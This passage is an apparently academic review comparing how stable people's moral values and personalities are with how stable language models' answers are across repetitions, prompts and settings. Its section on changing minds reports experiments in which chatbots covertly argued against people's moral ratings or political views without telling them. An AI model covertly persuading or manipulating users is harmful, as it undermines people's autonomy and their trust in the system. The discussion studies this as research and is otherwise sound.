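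Researchers outside the original laboratory have also found choice blindness. In Argentina, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) reversed people's answers to political statements, and many accepted the change. But participants were less confident about the reversed answers even when they did not object to them, and their voting intentions did not shift, unlike those in an earlier Swedish study. In 2018 the Lund group reported that people's political attitudes were still different a week later, and that the shift was larger if they had argued for the reversed answer. Independent researchers have tested this claim of lasting change less than choice blindness itself.

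Someone who accepts a switched answer may still have a view of her own. She may trust the sheet of paper more than her memory, or not want to tell a polite stranger that his form is wrong. Still, the experiments are good evidence that defending a moral position fluently is a poor sign of having held it for long. Participants produced reasons for a verdict they had never given, whereas people who heard Haidt's story of the brother and sister kept their verdict after running out of reasons.

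### Trying to change people's minds

In 2026 two teams used chatbots to try to change people's views and got results that seem to conflict. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Hong Kong in which 53 young adults rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who did poor work. In another, a teacher hit a dozing student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the events, the chatbot tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones, without telling the participant. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs.

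Two weeks later, 47 people rated the events again. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 just after it, and then to 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it had argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of these people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. The average hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Someone who gives an event an 8 on a day when she feels severe will probably give it a lower rating next time. If these ratings were about as repeatable as those of the sacrificial dilemmas, with a correlation of 0.66, they would move about a third of the way back to the overall average of roughly 5.5. That alone would lower a rating of 7.5 to 6.8 and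 raise one of 3.2 to 4.0. Drift could then explain the entire shift towards leniency after two weeks and about half of the shift towards strictness.

The neutral conversations are a weak check on this explanation, because their average combines high ratings drifting down with low ratings drifting up. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. Drift is also harder to square with the immediate changes, since people could remember their answers from five minutes before. Some persuasion probably happened, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers also chose events that people find moderately wrong, so that ratings had room to move, and participants' views on punishment did not change consistently. These changes fall far short of a change in anyone's foundational values.

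In the other, far larger experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

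The same experiment also found 21 points, so the 1 point does not measure how firmly people hold their views. The more likely explanation is that people pay little attention to an argument that appears only when the subject happens to arise. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Teng's participants had to spend five minutes on each event, so they certainly received the message, as did the people in the open conversation. In ordinary life, most people can change the subject, which may be why *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of mass persuasion by AI in real politics, although AI systems beat champion debaters in experiments.

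Chatbots seem to persuade people through facts and counterarguments rather than secrecy. *Just the Facts* (2026), a series of tests of chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories, found no detectable loss of effect when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The effect became much weaker when the AI could not use facts or counterarguments. People may change their opinion of a policy because they have learned something about its consequences, so a 21-point shift on an economic question does not necessarily mean that their values have changed.

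Policy opinions may also be easier to move than moral convictions. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, note that attitudes people regard as moral tend to survive direct challenges. It is unclear how long chatbots' effects last. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the changes from one conversation had disappeared at a follow-up more than two weeks later. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, the AI left people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days but did not make anyone more confident.

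Persuasion can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations averaging seven minutes had sizeable effects on political behaviour. It also notes that in earlier research, effects on attitudes often did not match effects on behaviour, so a change in someone's answers is an unreliable guide to how their actions will change.

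### Values, statements, judgements and acts

No study has tracked abstract values, general moral statements, judgements of cases, and acts in the same people over time, so any ranking of them by stability has to combine separate studies with different gaps between tests.

| What people repeated | Time between tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of basic values | Six weeks | 0.75 |
| Importance of basic values | One to two years | 0.56 |
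| Agreement with general moral statements | Varied | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Judgement of a single dilemma | About a week | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| Cheating in the same kind of test | About six months | 0.79 |
| Cheating in two different kinds of test | Varied | 0.23 |

Abstract values were the most stable, more so over six weeks than judgements of dilemmas were over one week. General moral statements came next, though their range of stability overlaps with those of the other two. The difference is small and may be due mainly to how researchers score the answers. A value score usually averages several questions, while each dilemma is a single question. If a value score averages three questions and has a retest correlation of 0.75, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a correlation of only about 0.50 for one question, which is lower than for any of the six dilemmas.

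Acts could go at either end of the list, depending on whether they are compared across similar or different situations. Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren were as consistent in cheating on the same kind of test as adults are in their values, and over a longer period. But a value is meant to guide choices across many situations, so it is fairer to compare cheating on different kinds of test, where the correlation was 0.23. By that measure acts come last, far behind the other three, and this is the only gap in the ranking that is clearly larger than the differences between studies.

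## Language models tested for stability beside people

Researchers have given language models most of the tests that psychologists give people, including moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and games with money, but have seldom given the same test to people at the same time. Two teams that did so got opposite results. Wang and colleagues found that models' personality scores varied more from one sitting to the next than people's did. In a newer and larger study, a model repeated its answers far more reliably than people did.

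### The same question again

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied how well a language model can predict what a particular person will say. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances, filled in a 44-question Big Five inventory and played five economic games for real money. In one game, they decided how much of a sum to give to another player. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

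For a 2026 revision of the paper, the team gave Claude Opus 5.5 one participant's interview at a time, told it to imitate that person, and asked it the same questions. A second version of the simulation also included the person's answers to other survey questions. The team ran both versions twice for 200 participants.

| | Interview only, two runs | Interview and survey answers, two runs | The same 200 people, two weeks apart |
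|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey: same answer | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Big Five: same answer to a question | 92% | 91% | 58% |
| Big Five: correlation of trait scores | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Economic games: same choice | 89% | 87% | 53% |
| Economic games: correlation of choices | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

The simulations were more repeatable on every measure, but this is weak evidence that the model has stable values. Both runs started from the same text, so only random sampling could change an answer. The people had lived through two weeks of news, moods and conversations between their two tests.

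*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tests how well models judge their own accuracy, found that some models produced identical text in all 40 repeats of a question. It calls this "code-stability, not alternate-form reliability", because identical repeats do not show that a model would give an equivalent answer to an equivalent question. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), a study of the values of eight models, repeated some of its scenarios after three to four weeks. The gap adds little, because unless the company updates the model in the meantime, this is the same test as asking again a second later.

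Claude was also imitating 200 Americans, so the consistency was in its impressions of them, which were sometimes wrong. In the economic games, its choices in one run correlated at 0.84 with its choices in the other, but only at about 0.1 with the real participants' choices. Claude consistently treated the same participants as generous, but it was mostly wrong about which ones were. The simulated participants were also too similar to each other, with only about half as much variation in their game choices as the real ones.

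The 80% for people probably understates how stable their attitudes were. Even on questions about their own lives and behaviour, participants gave the same answer only 85% of the time, though few such facts change in a fortnight. For social and moral attitudes the figure was 79%. Park and colleagues also report a measure that corrects for chance agreement, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People scored 0.63 on facts and behaviour and 0.62 on social and moral attitudes, so they were about as consistent in their moral attitudes as in describing their own lives. Many of their changed answers must therefore have come from hasty reading or vague answer options, and a model that avoids such slips does not necessarily have firmer values.

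People's choices with money were much less repeatable. The amount a participant gave away correlated at 0.45 with the amount they gave two weeks later, and the decision whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma correlated at only 0.31. (In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.) Even in the same situation, then, one such choice is a poor guide to the next, as Epstein would have expected of single acts.

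### Two human figures for one questionnaire

Park and colleagues give the correlation between people's personality scores at the two sittings as 0.95 in one place and 0.86 in another. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The 0.95 compares each person's five trait scores with the same person's five scores two weeks later. It is high if someone whose highest score was for agreeableness and whose lowest was for neuroticism shows the same pattern again. The 0.86 takes one trait at a time and compares people with each other, so it measures rank-order stability. (The 0.88 in the table is the same measure for the 200 people whose simulations ran twice.)

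A high score on the first measure is easier to get because many people have a similar pattern. A simulation given only demographic facts about a person, such as age and race, reached 0.73 on it, although its predictions were no closer to the true scores than the sample average was. The gap between the two measures is even larger for the economic games, at 0.90 and 0.44, because nearly everyone hands over more in some games than in others. The lower figures are the right ones for judging whether people keep their places relative to one another.

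The same caution applies to a result that seems to show very stable values in models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models a values questionnaire in different languages and found that each model's pattern of values hardly changed, with correlations between 0.954 and 0.991. The order of priorities is therefore not an accident of English wording, but models tend to share much of that order. In *Measuring the Authority Stack*, six models from six companies all had security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) among their top three values, and either power or pleasure at the bottom. A model could keep this shared order in every language and still be inconsistent about the few priorities on which models differ.

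### Stray passages and changed narrators

A stricter test changes something that should not affect the moral choice. Shaw and colleagues drew short emotional passages from a collection that people had already rated as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. They left out anything as serious as a death in the family, because that might be a valid excuse for neglecting a duty. They also put the word "Later" between the passage and the moral choice to make the two seem unconnected.

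Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, made the moral choice over 30 percentage points less often after an unpleasant passage than with no passage at all. When the comparison was with a neutral passage, such as one about getting ready for work, the largest average drop in any of the four models was a little over 10 points. Llama also chose the moral action less often after pleasant passages. So most of its drop came from having unrelated text before the question, which looks more like a weak model failing to stay on task than an effect of mood.

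GPT-4.1, the only large model of the four, was steadier. The passages had no reliable effect on how it judged other people, either in 500 everyday situations or in 250 long posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. But when GPT-4.1 had to choose an action itself in clear cases, unpleasant passages made it less likely to choose the moral one. The model's judgement may be steadier than its conduct, but the difference might also come from where Shaw and colleagues put the passages. They put them directly before the choices, but for judgements of others they put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context.

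The study takes its human comparison from older experiments, such as those with cinnamon rolls and lawnmowers, rather than from people who read the same passages. Those experiments measured what people did in real surroundings, and they belong to the same line of research as the experiment with the dime in the phone booth, which has not held up well. Reading about a foul smell before a hit-and-run dilemma may well have little effect on people. These results therefore don't show whether GPT-4.1 is more easily distracted than a person.

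Larger models can still change their verdicts when a story is told from a different point of view. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgements from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit post. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after trivial changes to the text but flipped when the point of view changed.

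A change of narrator may be relevant, because someone who describes his own quarrel may leave out what he did wrong, and a sensible reader might trust him less than a bystander. The study suggests that models use the narrator as a clue to facts the story does not state. People who read a dilemma twice with only the names changed switched sides 14% of the time, but this figure is not directly comparable with the 37.9%, which is a share of dilemmas rather than of answers. A fair comparison would need people to judge the same posts from both points of view.

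### When the task changes

Trhlik and colleagues made a more substantial change by varying the writing task. They used each model's choices to give every outcome a score, and the ratio of two scores is the rate at which the model exchanges one outcome for the other. They measured the shift in a rate by dividing its highest value across five settings (four writing tasks and the bare question) by its lowest, and the median shift was 2.47.

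That figure somewhat overstates how changeable the models are. It compares the two most extreme of five settings, so random error alone would push it above 1. Comparing the settings two at a time gives a typical shift of 1.55-fold. The ratio also becomes very large when one of the outcomes has a score near zero, which is probably why some pairs shifted more than 100-fold in one model. When the researchers used large sums of money as a fixed reference, the value of a human life still changed 1.89-fold at the median, which is a lot for something that a safety test might treat as a constant.

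Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive, with a median shift of 3.68. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive at 1.69. In a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three settings. Still, the order of all 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, which is reassuring about extreme cases such as nuclear war but is little evidence of stability in close ones.

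These shifts could be called instability or an if–then profile. They were far from random, which supports calling them a profile. On one model, changing the task produced a significant change in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the temperature. The task also moved the models in a common direction. Relative to its own average, each of the five models ranked countries in the Global South higher when writing a video script and lower when answering the bare question.

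But an individual's profile is what remains after subtracting the effect that a situation has on everyone. The shared swing towards the Global South is therefore an effect of the video script. Claude's treatment of debt is a better candidate for part of a profile, because writing for Reddit changed how Claude ranked debts against other sums of money much more than it changed most other models' rankings. Five settings are too few to test whether such patterns predict a model's choices in new tasks.

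These values may also not be the model's own, because a video script is for the user to read aloud and the model is writing in that person's voice. A speechwriter can likewise praise free trade for one client and tariffs for another without changing her mind. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. The distinction may hardly matter to users, who publish the same essay either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the model has lasting values.

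The same team ran a smaller test of whether models keep their rank order across settings, for example whether the model that sounds most agreeable in news articles also sounds most agreeable in Reddit posts. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts across five settings, and software scored the texts for emotions and Big Five traits. Agreement between the five rankings averaged 0.66 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.58 between pairs of settings ((5 × 0.66 − 1)/4).

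That is well above the 0.13 that Mischel and Peake found when they averaged different kinds of conscientious behaviour, and similar to the 0.58 that Diener and Larsen found for students' pleasant feelings in company and alone. The comparison is rough, because the measures are quite different, nine models are a small group, and the differences between the models were tiny, typically 0.3 percentage points. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people keep their rank order across situations while models do not.

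### Changing in the wrong way

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, ask whether models that express personality differently across contexts are being inconsistent or adapting as people do. They told models to have a high or low level of one Big Five trait and put them in four kinds of conversation: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision and comforting someone. The expected differences in word use appeared in all four. In an evaluation by another language model, the gap between high-trait and low-trait models was wide in small talk and joint decisions but narrower in the dispute and when comforting someone.

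Han, Kwon and Gratch see a resemblance between the models' behaviour and Fleeson's Whole Trait Theory. Both involve behaviour that varies with the setting, but Fleeson also showed that each person's distribution of behaviour recurs. A model that adapts to its setting may have a lasting distribution too, or it may produce whatever usually suits that kind of conversation, and testing four settings is not enough to tell which.

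Other research suggests that models adapt differently from people. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) measured 26 traits in people's Reddit posts. According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), about 72% to 74% of the variation was within individuals, which leaves roughly a quarter for lasting differences between them. Psychologists find a similar split when people rate their own behaviour, though some of the variation within individuals is measurement error. Models instructed to play a particular person were too consistent, in that they did not reproduce the changes that came with context.

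This does not contradict Trhlik and colleagues. A model can change a great deal from task to task and still not change where a particular person would. *Measure what Matters* (2025) assigned models various characters and asked what they would do in short scenarios. The scenario accounted for 39% of the variation in answers and the assigned character for less than 4%, which the paper treats as a minimum because the calculation left out interactions between character and scenario. In one large study of people's daily lives, differences between individuals accounted for 16% to 26% of the variation in momentary behaviour, so the assigned characters may be more alike than real people are. But the share due to scenarios depends on how different the scenarios are, as it does in Milgram's experiments, so the choice of scenarios could partly explain the gap.

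### Personality questionnaires in a new order

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave 25 openly available models two personality questionnaires with the questions in 250 different random orders. They set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all random sampling. They asked the questions one at a time and kept the earlier questions and answers in the context, so changing the order also changed the conversation before each question.

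Larger models varied less, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Keeping earlier answers in the context made models with more than 50 billion parameters more consistent but smaller ones much less consistent. Letting models reason before they answered usually increased the variation. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for genuinely consistent behaviour.

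However, they compare the models only with the spread of scores between people, not with how much one person's answers vary. Park and colleagues' data allow the second comparison, because their participants answered one of the same questionnaires twice, with the questions also in random order. The participants gave the same answer 58% of the time. Suppose a model answers a question with a 4 nine times out of ten and with a 5 the tenth time. Its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, and two of its answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that varies between two neighbouring options would need a standard deviation of about 0.46 for its answers to agree only 58% of the time.

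The calculation is approximate. If a model's variation is concentrated in certain questions, an average standard deviation of 0.3 could mean agreement of only about 70%, and the large models were somewhat above 0.3. The people also had two weeks between sittings, which should make them less consistent. Still, a model's instability can seem alarming on its own but looks fairly ordinary when compared with that of people who answer the same questions.

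### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A stable questionnaire score is of little use if it is unrelated to the respondent's behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that the later stage of training, on example answers and people's preferences, makes models describe themselves more consistently, reducing the variation in their Big Five scores by 40%. They then gave 12 models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and readiness to defer to the user's opinion.

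Only about 24% of the possible links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only Qwen3-235B's result was reliably above chance.

This result is hard to compare with most human research, which tests whether agreeable people behave differently from disagreeable ones. *The Personality Illusion* tested whether one model gave way more in the runs where it described itself as more agreeable. The human equivalent would be to test whether a woman gives way more on days when she rates herself as more agreeable. Training had also removed much of the variation in self-descriptions needed to detect such a link. The human standard came from published research rather than from people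 who did the same tasks, and the correlations in that research are themselves weak, seldom much above Mischel's 0.30.

When researchers in the same study told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable, but their readiness to adopt the user's opinion hardly changed. A lack of natural variation cannot explain this result, because the researchers changed the self-descriptions on purpose. This is good evidence that these models' descriptions of themselves can differ from their behaviour, as was the case for the ethicists who condemned eating meat and then ate it.

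### Bars, campuses and lost jobs

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBench*, told models that they were in a place such as a bar or a workplace, or that they had just been through an event such as a divorce or the loss of a job. The models then filled in a 60-question Big Five inventory. Without such a story, their scores were much the same across five trials. With a story, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for openness and extraversion rose by up to 10 points on a scale with a maximum of 60, and some of Claude Sonnet 4's scores rose by more than 7 points when it was told it was in a bar.

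The largest changes came from AutoGen, a framework for building agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places. AutoGen was running on GPT-4o-mini, which typically lost only about 2 points on its own, so the stability of the same weights can vary greatly between products.

Yu and colleagues print human figures beside those for the models, but the figures are hard to use because the units are probably not the same. The coefficient for being in a bar is 0.795 for people and 0.033 for Claude, which would make people far more changeable, but Claude's coefficient does not fit a rise of over 7 points. The instructions also told the models to take their imagined surroundings into account, so a model that answers differently after reading that it has lost its job may just be following instructions. It also doesn't have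 to live through the months after a job loss, as a person does.

### Trait-like features inside a model

Mischel and Shoda explained stable behaviour by a network of mental units that nobody could observe. Researchers can look for something similar in a language model and change it, which gives them a kind of evidence that psychologists cannot get from people.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, studied one model with 8 billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high and one low in the trait, and looked for features that responded much more to one kind than the other. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions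 and 31 of the others. When they reworded the texts, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature probably tracked meaning rather than particular words.

They then turned each feature up or down while the model gave advice on new situations, choosing between options that expressed more or less of the trait. The model normally chose the more extraverted option 45% of the time, compared with 66% when the feature was turned up and 40% when it was turned down. For neuroticism, the share rose from 21% to 44% when the feature was turned up and fell to 10% when it was turned down. The effect on openness was very small, with the share rising from 52% to 54% when the feature was turned up and staying at 52% when it was turned down. In tests of social skills, the changes also had side effects like those that psychologists associate with the traits in people. For example, more agreeableness improved anger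 management but made the model worse at some tasks that required assertiveness.

So one internal feature can influence behaviour in many situations, roughly as a mechanism for a global trait would have to. But changing the feature's activity artificially does not show that it is normally stable. To establish a stable trait, Zhang and colleagues would have to measure how active the feature is when nobody interferes with it, and whether that level stays similar across conversations.

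The evidence that if–then profiles have a basis inside the model is weaker. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found that questions on the same topic produced similar activity in parts of a model that the researchers had linked to personality, while different topics formed mostly separate clusters. This would help explain why a model reacts similarly to similar situations. But the researchers used a method that takes each question's topic as input and looks for the differences that best separate the topics, so some clustering is unsurprising. Questions on one topic also share vocabulary, which could itself make the activity similar.

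### Which comparisons are fair

Many of these models are small or out of date, but stronger models are not necessarily steadier. Question order affected larger models less, and stray passages affected GPT-4.1 less than the small models. But among the five models that wrote essays and scripts, the most capable changed most with the task. More capable models may be better at ignoring irrelevant details and also more responsive to what their task seems to require. Trhlik and colleagues mention that Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, also found that the model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, though only in a narrow set of questions about its welfare.

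The table sets the models' results beside the nearest human figures.

| What the researchers repeated or changed | Models | People | How well matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same social survey | 95–96% same answer (Park and colleagues) | 80% | Same questions, but no time passed for the model, which was imitating people |
| Same economic games | 87–89% same choice (Park and colleagues) | 53% | As above |
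| Personality questions in random order | Roughly 70–82% same answer if the standard deviation is 0.3 (estimated from Tosato and colleagues) | 58% | One questionnaire in common; people had a two-week gap |
| Rank order across settings | About 0.58 (estimated from Trhlik and colleagues) | 0.13 for conscientious acts, 0.58 for pleasant feelings | Different measures; only nine models |
| Share of variation due to the person or assigned character | About 3.7%, as a minimum (*Measure what Matters*) | 16–26% | Different situations and measures |
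| Self-description and behaviour | 52% of significant links in the expected direction (*The Personality Illusion*) | Direction taken from earlier research | Compares runs of one model, not different individuals |
| Imagined place or life event | Up to 10 points out of 60, more in one agent system (Yu and colleagues) | Figures in other units | Not matched |
| Unpleasant passage before a moral choice | Over 30 points in the worst case, about 10 against a neutral passage (Shaw and colleagues) | None for the same passages | Not matched |
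| Dilemma retold from another point of view | Verdict flips in 37.9% of dilemmas (*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*) | None for the same dilemmas | Not matched |
| Different writing task | Exchange rates shift 2.47-fold (Trhlik and colleagues) | None | Not matched |

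## Whether the contrast between people and models survives

Few studies have given people and models the same test under the same conditions, so measurements alone cannot settle whether the human–model contrast is right. Its defenders also have an argument about where stability comes from:

1. People have stable values.
2. Continuous memory and a single life produce that stability.
3. Language models have neither.
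4. So language models cannot have stability of the human kind.

Several writers on AI support the part about memory. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* describes statelessness, meaning that a model retains nothing between calls, as "the root of the identity problem". *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), a proposal for measuring whether an agent keeps its identity, makes a similar claim and adds that random sampling makes consistent traits hard to establish. *The Narrative Continuity Test* warns that a model with no lasting state to stabilise its priorities may mirror and reinforce a user's mistaken beliefs.

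Others dispute parts of the argument. Shaw and colleagues question whether even human moral judgements are stable, without taking sides in the person–situation debate. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, argues that people can feel they are the same person without remembering their past. Anthropic is trying to give Claude the kind of identity that the conclusion rules out. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes the company's wish for Claude to have "a settled, secure sense of its own identity", even though Claude may lose its memory when a conversation ends.

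Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The second premise is about what makes people stable, and a model might be stable for some other reason. The conclusion would follow only if nothing could be stable without continuous memory and a single life. Defining "stability of the human kind" as stability that comes from remembering one life would make the conclusion true by definition, but users could not use it to predict how a model will behave.

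### Are people stable enough?

The best case for the contrast rests on averages and long periods. Adults largely keep their rank order on traits and values for a decade or more, through new jobs, illnesses and divorces. Nobody has followed a language model through anything similar, and changing just the writing task can alter a model's choices. In the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, even Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about a factual question, which countries have higher life expectancy, differed significantly in six of the ten comparisons between settings. A person who knew the answer would presumably give the same one in a school essay and on Reddit.

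Epstein's daily records are good evidence that people have lasting tendencies, but weaker evidence that models lack them. A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so if users keep asking it the same mix of questions, its average behaviour over thousands of conversations will be almost the same next month as this month. Measured the way Epstein measured his students, it would look extremely consistent. Its average might change if half its users switched from essays to video scripts, but the students might also have looked less consistent if their daily lives had changed sharply halfway through the study.

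The opposite view is that the contrast fails as stated, because people give way to pressure too. Doris argues that behaviour is extraordinarily sensitive to circumstances, contrary to the common belief that good character "inoculates against shifting fortune". Milgram's results are the best evidence for this. Shaw and colleagues found that unpleasant passages made one small model, Qwen3-4B, more likely to call everyday actions wrong, by over 15 percentage points compared with neutral passages. They liken this to an experiment in which exposure to something disgusting made people less approving of gay marriage.

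Milgram's results refute the first premise if it means that people reliably act on their values whatever the circumstances, but not if it means only that people keep roughly the same priorities for years. The contrast between people and models looks most convincing when someone compares a person's priorities over twelve years with a model's lapse under one clever prompt. A fair comparison would be between a model's lapses and a person's.

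The instability of people also doesn't show that models are stable. If a clerk and a chatbot both give in to one persistent customer in five, neither is dependable. The clerk's failures remove one reason for thinking the chatbot is worse, but they don't make the chatbot more dependable. The two may also fail in different ways. The clerk might give in to flattery and the chatbot to an oddly worded request, so a safeguard designed for one could miss the other's mistakes.

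### People who cannot remember their lives

The second premise resembles a theory of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who is usually read as saying that people are the same as their earlier selves if they can remember what those selves did. Klein retells an objection by Thomas Reid, in which a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, becomes an officer who remembers the flogging, and ends up as a general who remembers being an officer but not the flogging. On Locke's theory, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy.

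Reid's puzzle is about personal identity, whereas the contrast between people and models is about values. The general could remember the flogging and no longer care about anything he cared about as a boy. Memory might still keep people's values stable, and people who have lost their memories offer a way to test this.

Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, studied D.B., a 78-year-old man whose heart had stopped during a basketball game. The lack of oxygen damaged his memory. The researchers read him 24 words, such as "car" and "lonely", and asked him to recall a specific event from his life related to each. Two healthy people of about his age did this for all 24 words, but D.B. could not recall a single real event. He also had trouble remembering anything new for more than a few moments.

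D.B. then rated how well 60 words for personality traits described him, and again a week later. He and the two healthy people also rated their own adult children, who rated themselves and their parents.

| Ratings compared | D.B. | Healthy people (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Own traits, one week apart | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Own traits, and the child's ratings of the parent | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| The child's traits, and the child's self-ratings | 0.23 | 0.61 |

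D.B. described himself about as consistently and accurately as the others did, although he was a poor judge of his daughter. His self-ratings correlated at 0.64 with her ratings of him, partly because people tend to rate almost everyone highly on desirable traits. His self-ratings also correlated at 0.30 with what the other two people's children said about their own parents. That is less than half of 0.64, so he did seem to know what he in particular was like.

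Klein and colleagues also describe K.C., who, after a motorcycle accident, could not recall any event from his life. His self-ratings from two sessions agreed 78% of the time, and they matched his mother's ratings of him 73% of the time.

However, people can know their traits without those traits being stable. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, K.C. was a thrill-seeking extravert before the accident and rather reserved after it. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, point out that his self-ratings matched his new personality rather than his old one.

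The opposite happened to K.R., a woman with severe Alzheimer's disease whom Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) describe in *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*. Her self-ratings two weeks apart correlated at 0.86, higher than D.B.'s. But they had little relation to how her daughter (0.31) or her caregiver (−0.11) currently saw her. They correlated much better with how her daughter (0.59) and son-in-law (0.79) rated her personality before the disease. A researcher who had only her questionnaires would have thought her unusually stable. A model that always describes itself the same way could also seem more stable than it is.

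There are two main explanations of how people with amnesia can know their own traits. Klein and colleagues think that people store summaries such as "I am friendly" separately from memories of particular events. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* uses this idea to explain the difference between K.C., who could still add to his general knowledge, and K.R., who could not. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest instead that patients imagine a situation and notice how they feel inclined to act. If so, the patients' answers reflected tendencies that did not depend on remembered events, which would be better evidence of lasting character than a stored description. Testing patients soon after their personality changed, before they had learned about the change, would help decide between these explanations, but Juskenaite and colleagues know of no such study.

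There is less evidence about values themselves. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who wrote that H.M., a famous patient with amnesia, had "beliefs, desires and values that are always present" and was glad that what doctors learned from him had helped others. This is one researcher's impression, but she had studied him closely.

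A formal test gave a less reassuring result. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied five men with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In the hardest dilemmas, most of which involved killing one person to save others, the patients approved of the harmful act 34% of the time, compared with 65% for healthy men. The two groups gave similar answers in easier cases. For example, none of the patients would have left an injured hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats.

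Losing memory may therefore change some moral judgements. But nobody had tested these men before their illness, and something other than the loss of their past may have been the cause. They said they relied on gut feeling and did not picture the hard cases in particular detail, whereas the healthy men imagined vivid scenes. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) reports another case that counts against Klein's view, in which a man who had lost memories of his past was less certain about his own traits.

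The evidence comes from single patients or very small groups, but D.B. and K.C. are good evidence that people can know their own character without remembering the events of their lives. So we can't assume that human stability, if it is real, must come from such memories. Temperament, habits, general knowledge and familiar surroundings could all contribute.

### What a model keeps

D.B. had a normal memory for most of his 78 years, so his case is evidence about how people keep their character, not how they acquire it. Acquiring it may well take a long life with a working memory. A model acquires its tendencies in training, and its weights preserve the effects of that training in every conversation, much as D.B.'s brain must have preserved the effects of experiences he could not recall. The third premise is therefore true in that a model on its own does not remember earlier conversations, but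 false if it implies that each conversation starts from nothing.

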